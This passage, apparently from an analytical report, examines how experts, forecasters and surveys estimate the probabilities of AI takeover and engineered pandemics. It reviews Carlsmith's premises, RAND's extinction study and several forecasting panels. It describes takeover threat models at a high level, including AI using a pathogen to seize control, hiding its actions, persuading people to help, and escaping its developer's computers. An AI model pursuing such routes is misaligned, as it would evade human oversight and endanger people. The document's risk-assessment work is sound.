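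Virologists and microbiologists know most about capability, meaning what an actor would have to achieve in a laboratory and how much of that depends on skills that written instructions don't convey. Even here, security specialists and scientists have disagreed about who has the capability. Well-known biosecurity experts had claimed that the growth of amateur biology could give terrorists the knowledge, tools and equipment they need, which *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* calls a myth.

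Security specialists study deliberate release, but a pathogen can also escape by accident. In that case, the first step is a decision to modify a pathogen for research. Biosafety specialists study how laboratories prevent escapes. *Unmet Expectations*, a survey of life scientists at one research institution, separates biosafety, which concerns inadvertent release and exposure, from biosecurity, which concerns deliberate harm. The two fields overlap in practice. Filippa Lentzos, Gregory Koblentz and Joseph Rodgers argue in the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2022) that oversight is falling behind the risks of accidental, reckless and malicious misuse.

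Once a pathogen is circulating, epidemiologists can estimate how fast it spreads, and they have had plenty of feedback from natural outbreaks. Public health specialists study the response, but mostly to outbreaks much milder than the worst that engineering might produce. *Why public health needs to engage with Existential Risk Studies* notes that existential and global catastrophic risks remain largely outside mainstream public health.

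### Where the two chains meet

AI can contribute to an engineered pandemic in two ways. It can help a human attacker, which makes the capability step easier and involves no takeover. AI systems can also be the attacker and use a pathogen to gain control. In that case the intent comes from a failure of alignment, so terrorism specialists have little to offer on it, but virologists and epidemiologists are still the experts on the later steps. This second kind of event is both an AI takeover and an engineered pandemic, so adding the two probabilities counts it twice.

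AI researchers who include a pathogen in a takeover scenario rely on biology they don't study. In 2025, researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, started from familiar hazards and asked whether AI could use them to cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, described it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team was a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician. The other two members, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon, had worked on RAND's earlier assessment of catastrophic risks (2024), Lathrop on AI and Moon on nuclear war.

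Vermeer's team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They examined whether AI could cause extinction through nuclear war, pathogens or climate change, leaving aside whether it would try. They concluded that launching every nuclear warhead would probably leave survivors, because people are too numerous and dispersed. They also concluded that ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, though very large quantities of much more potent greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable.

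The team considered pathogens a plausible extinction threat. They calculated that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. They thought a combination of pathogens could probably come closer to killing everyone. The main obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves, and AI would have to reach them too. This judgment draws on epidemiology and knowledge of how people live in remote places, but little on AI expertise.

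The obstacle applies to extinction, and a takeover could succeed without it. AI systems might gain control after a pandemic that killed far fewer people, or by threatening one. The team's work therefore bears mainly on the step after takeover, and it doesn't yield a number to multiply into a chain. They doubted that probabilities of extinction were useful for policy and did not try to produce one. Instead, they listed four things that AI would need:

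- an objective of causing extinction;
- control of the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing;
- the ability to keep going without human support.

They concluded that the attempt would fail if any of the four conditions were missing. These conditions could serve as steps in another chain, which would need experts on alignment, infrastructure, persuasion and automation.

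The scenario they described was also a long way from a takeover. According to ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), people oversee and carry out the biological attack in the RAND report's scenario. For AI systems to be the attackers, they would have to replace or recruit those people, which again raises the question of how much an AI system can do in the physical world.

In October 2026, a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* named 17 threats to health this century. It gave only two of them "extinction potential": nuclear conflict and malicious AI, including the use of AI to create bioweapons (Dockrill, 2026, *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*). The commission had no historical record to model, so it took its odds of extinction from the 2022 forecasting tournament (Anderson, 2026, *Is The World Ending?*). Its list has a separate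 entry for natural pandemics, but none for a pandemic that people engineered without AI.

Governments have begun to rehearse for the two dangers together. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on exercises about a scenario in which advanced AI helps people develop viruses. The capabilities it proposes include better biological surveillance, monitoring of how the technology spreads, and more intelligence work. Such exercises bring together specialists on different steps, who can at least learn what each assumes about the others' steps.

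### Objections to multiplying the steps

Anyone estimating the probability of one step in a chain has to assume that the earlier steps have happened, which is easy to forget when different people estimate different steps. If a political scientist agrees with Carlsmith on everything but isn't told to assume the earlier steps, she will put the chance that AI disempowers humanity at 5.4% instead of 40%, because her estimate already includes the chance of those steps. A regulator who multiplies 5.4% into the chain will get 0.7%, about a seventh of the correct result.

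Experts can make a milder version of this mistake even when they know the rule. Carlsmith warns that people may fail to imagine how much they would learn if the earlier premises came true, and so treat the steps as less connected than they are. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careful or careless. In a careless world, companies have an 80% chance of releasing dangerous systems, and if they do, governments have an 80% chance of failing to stop them. In a careful world, both chances are 20%. If an expert on companies and an expert on governments each average over the two worlds, both will say 50%, and multiplying their answers gives 25%. The true chance of both failures is 34%, because a dangerous release is evidence that the world is careless.

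An earlier step can also make the next one less likely. A serious accident, for example, might frighten governments into acting. In both cases, the solution is to describe the situation to the expert before asking. A security specialist can't say whether governments would regain control "after the earlier steps" without knowing which systems caused the damage and what the public knows about them.

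Another objection is that if people are reluctant to call anything more than 90% likely, every extra step lowers the overall estimate, whether or not it adds real doubt. Six steps that each deserve 99% multiply to 94%, but at 90% each they multiply to 53%, and ten steps at 90% give 35%. Carlsmith cites Yudkowsky, who calls this mistake the "Multiple Stage Fallacy".

Carlsmith's main reply is that using fewer steps can hide how many things have to go wrong, and that some outcomes do require many conditions. He also checked his estimate with a three-premise version. He assigned 65% to APS systems being feasible, 35% to alignment being much harder than building something that merely looks attractive, and 20% to deployed systems then disempowering humanity on a catastrophic scale. These multiply to 4.6%, close to the 5.1% from six premises. He restated both versions as arguments that humanity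 would be fine, and got about 95%.

The agreement between the two estimates is only partly reassuring, because Carlsmith says he had become used to thinking in terms of the six premises, so the second set of answers was not independent of the first. The estimates are also slightly inconsistent. The shorter version covers every scenario in the longer one, plus some in which nobody has strong incentives to build APS systems, so its probability should be at least as high, but his estimate for it is half a percentage point lower. That gap is trivial compared with the other uncertainties. Carlsmith's low estimates for every premise multiply to about 1%, and his high estimates to about 40%. Six premises at 46% each would give 1%, and six at 86% would give 40%, so moderate disagreements about each premise compound into a very wide range.

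A more serious problem is that a chain describes only one route. Carlsmith says his premises give a lower bound, even on the probability of catastrophe from power-seeking AI before 2070. For instance, developers might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, and he would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He leaves out scenarios in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) collects a variety of scenarios in which AI leads to the death of all or almost all humans, which suggests how much a single chain can miss.

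A pandemic chain that starts with hostile intent leaves out laboratory accidents. The *Lancet* commission also left out "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. Dockrill reports that the commission thought it was too early to quantify the danger because nobody has yet created such an organism.

Analysts can cover several routes to a catastrophe by drawing up a chain of steps for each, multiplying the probabilities within each chain and adding the results, as long as no event appears in more than one chain. They can never be sure that the list of chains is complete. Carlsmith defends his own chain more modestly, saying that if he learned one of its premises was false, he would be much less worried for at least the next half-century. The chain therefore contains most of what worries him, but someone who feared a different route would learn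 little from this.

Carlsmith also has a doubt that points towards a lower estimate. The argument feels to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that visions of the future like this are generally wrong. Splitting the argument into steps doesn't remove this doubt, but it lets a critic say which step she disbelieves. A single figure for takeover wouldn't show whether a disagreement is about engineering or politics.

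### Steps that no discipline studies

The step from a large AI failure to permanent disempowerment is the hardest to assign to a discipline, because the field that would study recovery from such a failure has barely formed. Political scientists study how states lose and regain control of territory, and emergency planners study disasters, but here the opponent would be an AI system that might be more capable than the people trying to stop it. Carlsmith gave this step a 40% probability because he thought the world might still recover, though its position would already be dire.

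The future intentions of people who can't yet build a pathogen are hard to predict. Security scholars study groups that have tried to obtain biological weapons, but they know much less about people who would try only if AI made it easy, because those people have left no record.

The question of how much damage humanity could survive falls between epidemiology, demography and economics. A pandemic might kill a large part of the population without ending civilisation, or it might start a collapse that killed many more. 80,000 Hours' *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks* describes judgments about how large an event would threaten civilisation as highly controversial, and accepts that the threshold could be much higher or lower. Estimates of extinction risk from pathogens depend on this step, and virologists have no particular training for it.

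Nobody has clear responsibility for the links between steps, either. An epidemiologist can estimate how a given virus would spread, and a terrorism scholar can estimate who might want to release one, but the kind of attacker affects which virus is used and therefore how it spreads. Existential risk studies, an interdisciplinary field that treats such dangers as one class of problem, is the closest thing to a discipline that covers these links. Its researchers have had no more feedback than anyone else on whether the combined estimates are right.

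## What AI researchers, alignment researchers and forecasters say about AI takeover

A regulator can ask people for the probability of the whole catastrophe instead of combining estimates of separate steps. Researchers have put such questions to AI experts and forecasters several times since 2021, but rarely about takeover itself. More often they asked about outcomes that are easier to define, such as extinction or the death of a tenth of humanity.

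### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which produced the medians of 1.01% and 0.012% for pathogens, ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, it brought together 80 experts on particular dangers and 89 superforecasters. They forecast alone, then in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading other teams' arguments. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* explains that the organisers wanted participants to make accurate forecasts and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Forecasts closed on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

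The institute approached organisations that work on existential risk, looked for experts in university departments and company laboratories, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. Independent analysts then chose the best qualified of several hundred volunteers and sorted them by subject, counting 32 as AI experts. The experts included well-published AI researchers from leading laboratories, but they had all volunteered for a tournament about existential risk, so the AI experts' answers don't show what a typical machine learning researcher thought.

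Participants estimated the probability that, by 2100, AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humans within a five-year period. The median was 12% among the 30 AI experts who answered and 2.13% among 88 superforecasters. For human extinction caused by AI, the median was 3% among the experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters.

The AI experts' median forecast was 5.6 times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and 7.9 times for extinction, so most of the disagreement was about whether AI would cause a catastrophe. Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe suggests that the AI experts expected about 25% of AI catastrophes to end in extinction, and the superforecasters about 18%. These percentages are rough because the person at the median on one question may not be at the median on the other.

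The two groups disagreed most, in relative terms, about the near future. The AI experts' median probability of a catastrophe by 2030 was 0.35%, 35 times the superforecasters' 0.01%. For a catastrophe by 2050, the medians were 5% and 0.73%, a ratio of about 7. Which group a regulator consults therefore matters even more when she is judging a policy that would reduce the risk only in the next few years.

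The superforecasters' median probability of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 9.05%. They put the probability of one caused by nuclear weapons at 4%, and of one caused by AI at about half that. Four months of discussion changed few minds in either group, even though participants could earn money by persuading one another.

### Machine learning researchers and staff of safety organisations

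In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Their question about catastrophe covered human extinction and similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, so it is closer to takeover than the tournament's questions are. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 of them answered it, giving a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

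The difference between the median and the mean shows how much these researchers disagreed. Half of them said 5% or less and so contributed at most 2.5 points to the mean, which means the other half must have averaged at least 27%. A regulator who reads that "AI researchers say 5%" would miss that hundreds of them gave estimates as high as those of many alignment researchers.

The median was 10% when the question named human inability to control AI as the cause, so wording could have affected the results. Non-response could have too, since only about 15% of the researchers Grace and colleagues invited took part. The survey is three years old, and AI systems have improved enormously since, but it remains a common reference point. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the same question to 241 AI models from 33 developers and compared their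 answers with the researchers' 1,321 answers.

Other evidence suggests that concern among AI researchers is widespread. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. This doesn't show how likely they think a catastrophe is, because someone who puts the chance at 1% may still favour a delay.

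Alignment researchers have given higher estimates. In 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment nonprofit, surveyed about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, many of them at AI safety organisations, and 44 replied. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30% and the mean about 40%. He also asked how likely such a loss was because of too little technical research on AI safety, and the median answer was 20%.

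Bensinger's question set no deadline and did not require anyone to die. It is close to the last step of Carlsmith's argument, and both call for moral philosophy because a respondent has to decide which futures would be much worse than others. Carlsmith estimated the probability of catastrophe by 2070 through one route. His original estimate of 5% and later one of more than 10% are well below the median answer of 30% to Bensinger's question, but part of that difference must come from Carlsmith's deadline and the routes he left out.

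### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute began a larger, ongoing survey in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its first three rounds. The 339 experts surveyed were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Twenty of those from industry worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The institute also puts the same questions to 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

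Murphy and colleagues looked for experts policymakers would be likely to consult, such as highly cited scientists, rather than people who study catastrophe. The early questions were about what AI would be able to do and how widely people would use it, including how much electricity it would consume and whether it would help solve a famous mathematical problem.

The four professional groups gave similar answers. The institute made 408 comparisons between pairs of groups on questions about AI progress, and 32 of them (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about 20. Superforecasters differed from the experts more often, expecting less progress in 26% of forecasts and more in 4%, with no statistically significant difference in the rest.

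With two groups of 76, a test at this threshold will miss a difference of a third of a standard deviation about half the time, so a small difference could have gone unnoticed. But individual experts disagreed a great deal. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the total variation in forecasts came from disagreement between people and about half from each person's own uncertainty. On this evidence, whether someone is a computer scientist or an economist is a poor guide to which side of those disagreements they are on.

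By spring 2026, experts and superforecasters agreed even more closely about AI's progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the eighth wave of its panel survey, which asked about AI that could outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a competitive cost. In both groups, the median forecast was an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Since the previous summer, superforecasters had also raised their estimates of AI's effect on society about twice as much as experts had.

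The ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and covered major risks. Its definition of a catastrophe, AI directly causing the death of over a tenth of humanity within five years, was nearly the same as the tournament's. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives medians for two scenarios for 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) adds the experts' medians without any assumption about AI progress and compares them with forecasts by four leading AI models.

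| Who estimated an AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Panel experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Panel experts, assuming slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Panel experts, assuming rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models, September 2026 (median) | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

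The institute's summary of the wave gives one median for all the experts rather than one per discipline. The finding that disciplines differ little therefore comes from questions about AI's progress and adoption, not about catastrophe.

An expert who accepted the medians for both scenarios would put her estimate for 2100 at 2% if she were certain of slow progress and at 10% if she were certain of rapid progress. Both optimists and pessimists on the panel wrote that faster progress raises the risk by leaving less time for policy and society to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before anything killed a tenth of humanity. This disagreement is about Carlsmith's later steps, on damage and recovery.

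The panel's forecasts don't show how likely the experts think the rapid scenario is. In its first report, the institute wrote that the average expert gave it a 23% chance, but the question had asked what share of panel members would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario fitted best. The institute reworded the result after readers objected. An expert could forecast a 23% share while thinking there is no chance that a majority will choose that scenario.

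A regulator has reason to be cautious about counting AI models as another group of forecasters. One model matched the superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark in July 2026, but the models differ among themselves. Their forecasts for 2050 range from 1.5% for Anthropic's Opus 5 to 7.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Their median for 2100 is 12.3%, which is more than double the panel experts' 5% and, by chance, almost equal to the tournament experts' 12%. The models also learned from text that people wrote, including much of the argument about AI risk, so their agreement with a group of experts may be no more independent than that of Goldman's expert Y, who merely follows X.

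### Where the disagreement lies

Disciplines on the panel gave similar answers despite the large gap in the tournament, perhaps because the two comparisons concern different questions. People can agree about what AI will be able to do in 2040 and still disagree about whether it will seek power, whether companies will deploy it anyway and whether governments could regain control. Experts and superforecasters on the panel now expect human-level AI at nearly the same time, but this agreement covers little more than the first step of Carlsmith's argument.

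How the researchers defined their groups also matters. The panel sorts people by profession, while the tournament recruited many of its experts because they worked on existential risk. The panel's policy experts include people from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which studies risks from advanced AI, and the AI Now Institute, which focuses on the harm AI companies do today. If people at the two institutes gave very different estimates of takeover risk, the median for policy experts would not show it.

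The disagreement may therefore lie mainly between people who study the risk of takeover and everyone else, rather than between academic disciplines. The best evidence comes from the institute's two groups of experts, who answered nearly the same question about 2100. The median was 12% among the tournament's AI experts and 5% among the panel's experts. The panel's median was lower even though it answered almost four years later, after AI had improved much faster than most forecasters expected, which should have raised its estimates. The panel includes economists and policy experts as well as AI researchers, so the two groups aren't directly comparable. But the panel's professions expected similar progress from AI, so the mix of professions seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

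Many respondents to both Bensinger's and Grace's surveys knew machine learning, but the median risk estimate was 30% in Bensinger's survey of people who worked on AI risk and 5% in Grace's survey of people who had published on AI in general. The questions differed a lot, and the respondents also differed in how familiar they were with ideas about alignment.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes another of the institute's projects, in which 22 people who disagreed about the risk worked together to find out why. The concerned group, all of them domain experts, put the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Because the organisers chose people who disagreed, this 167-fold gap doesn't show how far apart typical experts and superforecasters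 are. But it does show that the gap can be much too large for the speed of AI progress to explain, since the panel's estimates for 2100 differed only by a factor of five between its slow and rapid scenarios.

Public estimates of the risk vary widely, even among researchers in the same field. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared computer science's highest award for their work on deep learning. Axios reports that Hinton has put the chance of "doom" at 10% to 20%, while LeCun considers it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton called such numbers a "wild guess". Elon Musk has given about 20%, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, between 10% and 25%. Roman Yampolskiy, who works on AI safety, has given 99.99%.

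In September 2026, several alignment researchers warned that the danger from AI was close. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes Anthropic's head of alignment science as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. According to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high". *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

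Anthropic's head of alignment science gives a much higher estimate than the panel, whose median was a 2% chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity before 2050. If AI killed everyone within a decade, the panel's event would also have happened, so anyone who gives extinction more than a 10% chance should give the panel's event at least as high a probability. Shendruk objects that a figure like 10% sounds scientific but has no data behind it. That is a fair criticism of the number's precision, but the panel's 2% also rests on judgment.

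People who are concerned about AI risk can also give high estimates without having any particular expertise. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard University event. Before the event, their mean estimate of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5%, about three times the mean among Grace's AI researchers. The audience had chosen to attend a discussion of existential risk, and they picked from ranges of probabilities instead of giving an exact number. A high estimate is therefore not a sign that someone has studied the problem, even if many people who have studied it give high estimates.

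A regulator setting priors on AI takeover would learn less from adding another academic discipline than from deciding whether to include alignment researchers. In the surveys, that choice changes the highest median several-fold. To test the explanation directly, researchers would have to ask everyone the same question at the same time and sort the answers by whether each person works on catastrophic risk.

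### One person, several answers

The surveys define their events so differently that one person could truthfully give very different answers to each. For example, the panel's experts gave a median probability of 62% to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, but 2% to an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by then. The panel can therefore seem alarmed or fairly calm, depending on which figure a journalist reports. Superforecasters gave the smaller event 70%, more than the experts did, although in the tournament they had been much less worried than the AI experts about mass death.

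The word "catastrophe" causes the most confusion. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of risk using the Delphi method, in which experts answer over several rounds and see the group's results in between. Axios charted their estimates of the chance of catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 if companies carry on as they are. The highest was 21.5%, for dangerous AI capabilities, which is about seventy times the panel's 0.3% for a catastrophe by 2030.

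The definitions explain most of that difference. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the MIT experts' catastrophes included any event with more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The panel's closest match is the event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The panel's experts gave a one-in-four chance that this event, if it happens, will come by 2031. A quarter of 62% is about 16%, which isn't far from 21.5%, so the two groups may disagree very little.

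Definitions also account for part of the gap in the adversarial collaboration. Its organisers defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, in which world output stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below a million, for at least a million years. They also asked for the probability that more than 60% of humans would die within a five-year period before 2100. The concerned group's median on that question was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%, a ratio of 32, compared with 167 for existential catastrophe. The sceptics apparently thought that humanity would recover from most disasters of that size, while the concerned group thought it usually would not. Neither AI researchers nor superforecasters have had any feedback on their judgements about the survival of civilisation.

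None of these events is the same as takeover. Some people who worry about takeover expect it to happen in a booming economy, with the AI systems or whoever controls them keeping some humans alive. That outcome wouldn't meet the adversarial collaboration's definition, and if few people died, it wouldn't meet the panel's or the tournament's either. It would probably count in Grace and colleagues' survey, which included permanent disempowerment. A famine caused by an AI system that hadn't gained control over anything would count as a catastrophe for the panel and the tournament, but it wouldn't be a takeover.

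Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance of a permanent takeover this century, that a third of takeovers would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and that there is a further 1% chance of AI killing that many people without taking over. She would answer about 10% to Grace and colleagues' question and 4.3% to the panel's. If she also thought that half of all takeovers would leave a future as good as any other, her answer to Bensinger's question about AI systems not doing what people intended would be closer to 5%. Before combining answers from several surveys, a regulator would have to ask each group how likely a takeover is to involve mass death, and how likely AI is to cause mass death without a takeover.

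## What economists add and what they borrow

Economists made up a fifth of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, and their forecasts of AI progress were similar to those of the other professions. Their own field covers what happens once a technology exists, including how quickly firms adopt it, what limits the growth it brings, and how companies and governments respond to incentives. This knowledge bears on the parts of Carlsmith's argument about whether companies will want to deploy dangerous systems and how much care they will take.

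Economists tend to expect slow adoption because electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to have measurable effects on productivity. They also look for bottlenecks. Suppose two kinds of work each take up half of all labour, and people want the two products in fixed proportions. If AI did all of the first kind for nothing, every worker could move to the second, and output would double but rise no further. Spread over 25 years, a doubling adds less than three percentage points a year to growth.

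Economists predict that companies will take more risk than is good for society. In *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture published by the Australian Treasury, the economist and government minister Andrew Leigh explains that a company keeps much of the profit from a more capable system but bears only a fraction of the harm if it causes a disaster. Companies also have too little incentive to do safety work, because much of the benefit goes to rivals, other countries and future generations. The prospect of lawsuits, which Carlsmith hoped would make managers careful, is a weak deterrent against the largest disasters because a company can't lose more than it is worth. This argument is a reason to raise Carlsmith's estimates, but it doesn't show by how much.

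### Growth forecasts under three scenarios

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) compares forecasts from 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public, surveyed between October 2025 and February 2026. Of the economists, 24 worked on AI, 43 worked on growth and technology, and two came from a list of famous economists. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, and about 3% completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, but weighting the answers to correct for this made little difference.

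Respondents forecast the US economy in 2030 and 2050, first taking everything into account and then assuming slow, moderate or rapid progress in AI by 2030. The slow and rapid scenarios are similar to those used by the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, it can compress years of research into months or days. The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely firms use it, so a respondent could assume rapid progress and still expect slow adoption.

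The table gives each group's average probability for the rapid scenario, then its median forecasts of annual growth in the five years to 2050. Growth in the five years to 2025 averaged 2.4%.

| Group | Chance of rapid progress | Growth, everything considered | If slow | If moderate | If rapid | Middle half of forecasts, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14.0% | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 3.0% to 4.5% |
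| Superforecasters | 12.6% | 2.5% | 2.2% | 2.6% | 4.0% | 2.6% to 5.0% |
| AI experts | 16.1% | 3.0% | 2.6% | 4.0% | 5.3% | 3.1% to 10.0% |

The economists' rapid scenario would leave the US economy 25% larger in 2050 than their overall forecast would, but the scenario's 3.5% annual growth is still below the 4.06% that the United States averaged from 1951 to 1973. No group's median came near the 30% that some writers on AI have discussed. Economists attributed their caution mainly to slow adoption, but also to ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy, chips and data centres. Karger and colleagues suspect that some respondents kept their forecasts too close to past growth because the survey showed charts of it beside the questions.

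The median AI expert forecast 1.8 points more growth than the median economist, but the middle half of the AI experts' forecasts covered 6.9 points, and at least a quarter of the AI experts expected less growth than the median economist did. Karger and colleagues conclude that differences between groups are small compared with those within them. This is less true of the economists, whose middle half covered only 1.5 points. A regulator who knows only someone's profession can therefore roughly predict an economist's growth forecast, but can predict very little about an AI expert's.

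### What the forecasters disagree about

Two economists can forecast different growth because one expects faster progress in AI, or because they expect different effects from the same progress. The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that the first kind of disagreement mattered more. Karger and colleagues tested this by dividing the variance of the forecasts, a measure of how widely they spread around their average, between the two kinds. Their method compares individuals within a group rather than comparing groups.

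The researchers had asked for a central forecast and for the values that growth had a 10% and a 90% chance of falling below. They fitted a bell curve to each economist's answers, one for the overall forecast and one for rapid progress. Since the overall forecast must be a weighted mixture of growth under rapid progress and growth otherwise, they could then calculate what each economist implicitly expected if progress was slow or moderate. Finally, they pooled everyone's curves and split the variance of the result:

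$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = E[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid R, I)] + E[\mathrm{Var}(E[Y \mid R, I] \mid R)] + \mathrm{Var}(E[Y \mid R])$$

Here Y is growth, R is whether progress is rapid, and I is the forecaster. The first term is each forecaster's own uncertainty about growth when the scenario is known. The second is disagreement between forecasters about growth in the same scenario. The last comes from not knowing which scenario will happen, and it divides into each forecaster's own uncertainty and disagreement between forecasters.

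Karger and colleagues illustrate the method with two invented forecasters. One gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% if not. The other gives it a 10% chance and expects growth of 6% if it happens and 2.4% if not. The table compares these two with the real economists.

| Share of variance | Invented pair | Economists, growth to 2030 | Economists, growth to 2050 |
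|---|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty about growth in a known scenario | 7.8% | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement about growth in a known scenario | 3.1% | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 78% | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 11% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The two invented forecasters disagree mostly about AI, as Cunningham expected real forecasters to. The economists disagreed about AI's effects roughly fifty times as much as about its pace, but most of the variance in their forecasts came from each economist's own uncertainty, not from disagreement. The AI experts showed the same pattern. Disagreement about effects accounted for 31.1% of the variance in their forecasts for 2050, and disagreement about pace accounted for 0.4%.

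The pace matters so little because the economists expected growth to 2030 to be only about one percentage point higher under rapid progress than otherwise. The middle half of them put the chance of rapid progress between 7% and 20%, so moving from one end of that range to the other would change an overall growth forecast by about 0.13 percentage points.

The method may understate disagreement about AI. Two people who both assume the rapid scenario may imagine different AI systems, and the calculation then counts their disagreement as one about economics. Combining the slow and moderate scenarios has the same effect, though it is probably small, because the economists' median forecasts for 2030 in those two scenarios were only 0.6 points apart. Karger and colleagues also say that their sample may have missed the people in the industry who expect the fastest progress. On the Longitudinal Expert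 AI Panel, the median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% probability in February 2026, twice the median in this survey, although the two groups of economists forecast similar growth in each scenario.

### Why growth forecasts reveal little about takeover

Economists in the survey forecast only 3.5% growth even though they were told to assume that AI surpassed people at most tasks. Their modest forecasts reflect slow adoption and bottlenecks, so they don't imply that AI would be too weak to take over. AI systems might be able to seize control long before most firms had learned to use them.

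Some routes to AI takeover depend on how widely AI is adopted. The median economist expected generative AI to assist with 10.1% of American working hours in 2030, or 24.2% under rapid progress, compared with an estimated 3.35% in 2024. If AI systems could gain control only after companies and governments everywhere had come to depend on them, these forecasts would be a reason to expect a takeover later. They would not be a reason to expect a later takeover by systems that escaped from their developer's computers.

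Forecasts of this kind can also conceal a belief in catastrophe. Suppose an economist who hasn't considered takeover gives a median growth forecast of 3.5% under rapid progress, with a one-in-ten chance of growth below 1%. She then decides that there is a 5% chance of a takeover that wrecks the economy. If her original forecast followed a bell curve, her median falls only to about 3.4%, and her 10th percentile falls from 1% to about 0.3%. The middle half of the real economists' 10th-percentile forecasts ran from 0% to 2%, so nobody reading the results could tell that she had changed her mind.

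Some respondents did mention such dangers in their written explanations. One economist thought humanity might lose control of AI systems or of global stability, destroying most of civilisation and "reducing GDP growth to 0". But Karger and colleagues didn't ask how likely this was, and a takeover could also happen in a booming economy. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, reports that some of the respondents who forecast the highest growth doubted that American GDP would still be a relevant measure, or that the United States would still exist.

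### Where economists get their probabilities of extinction

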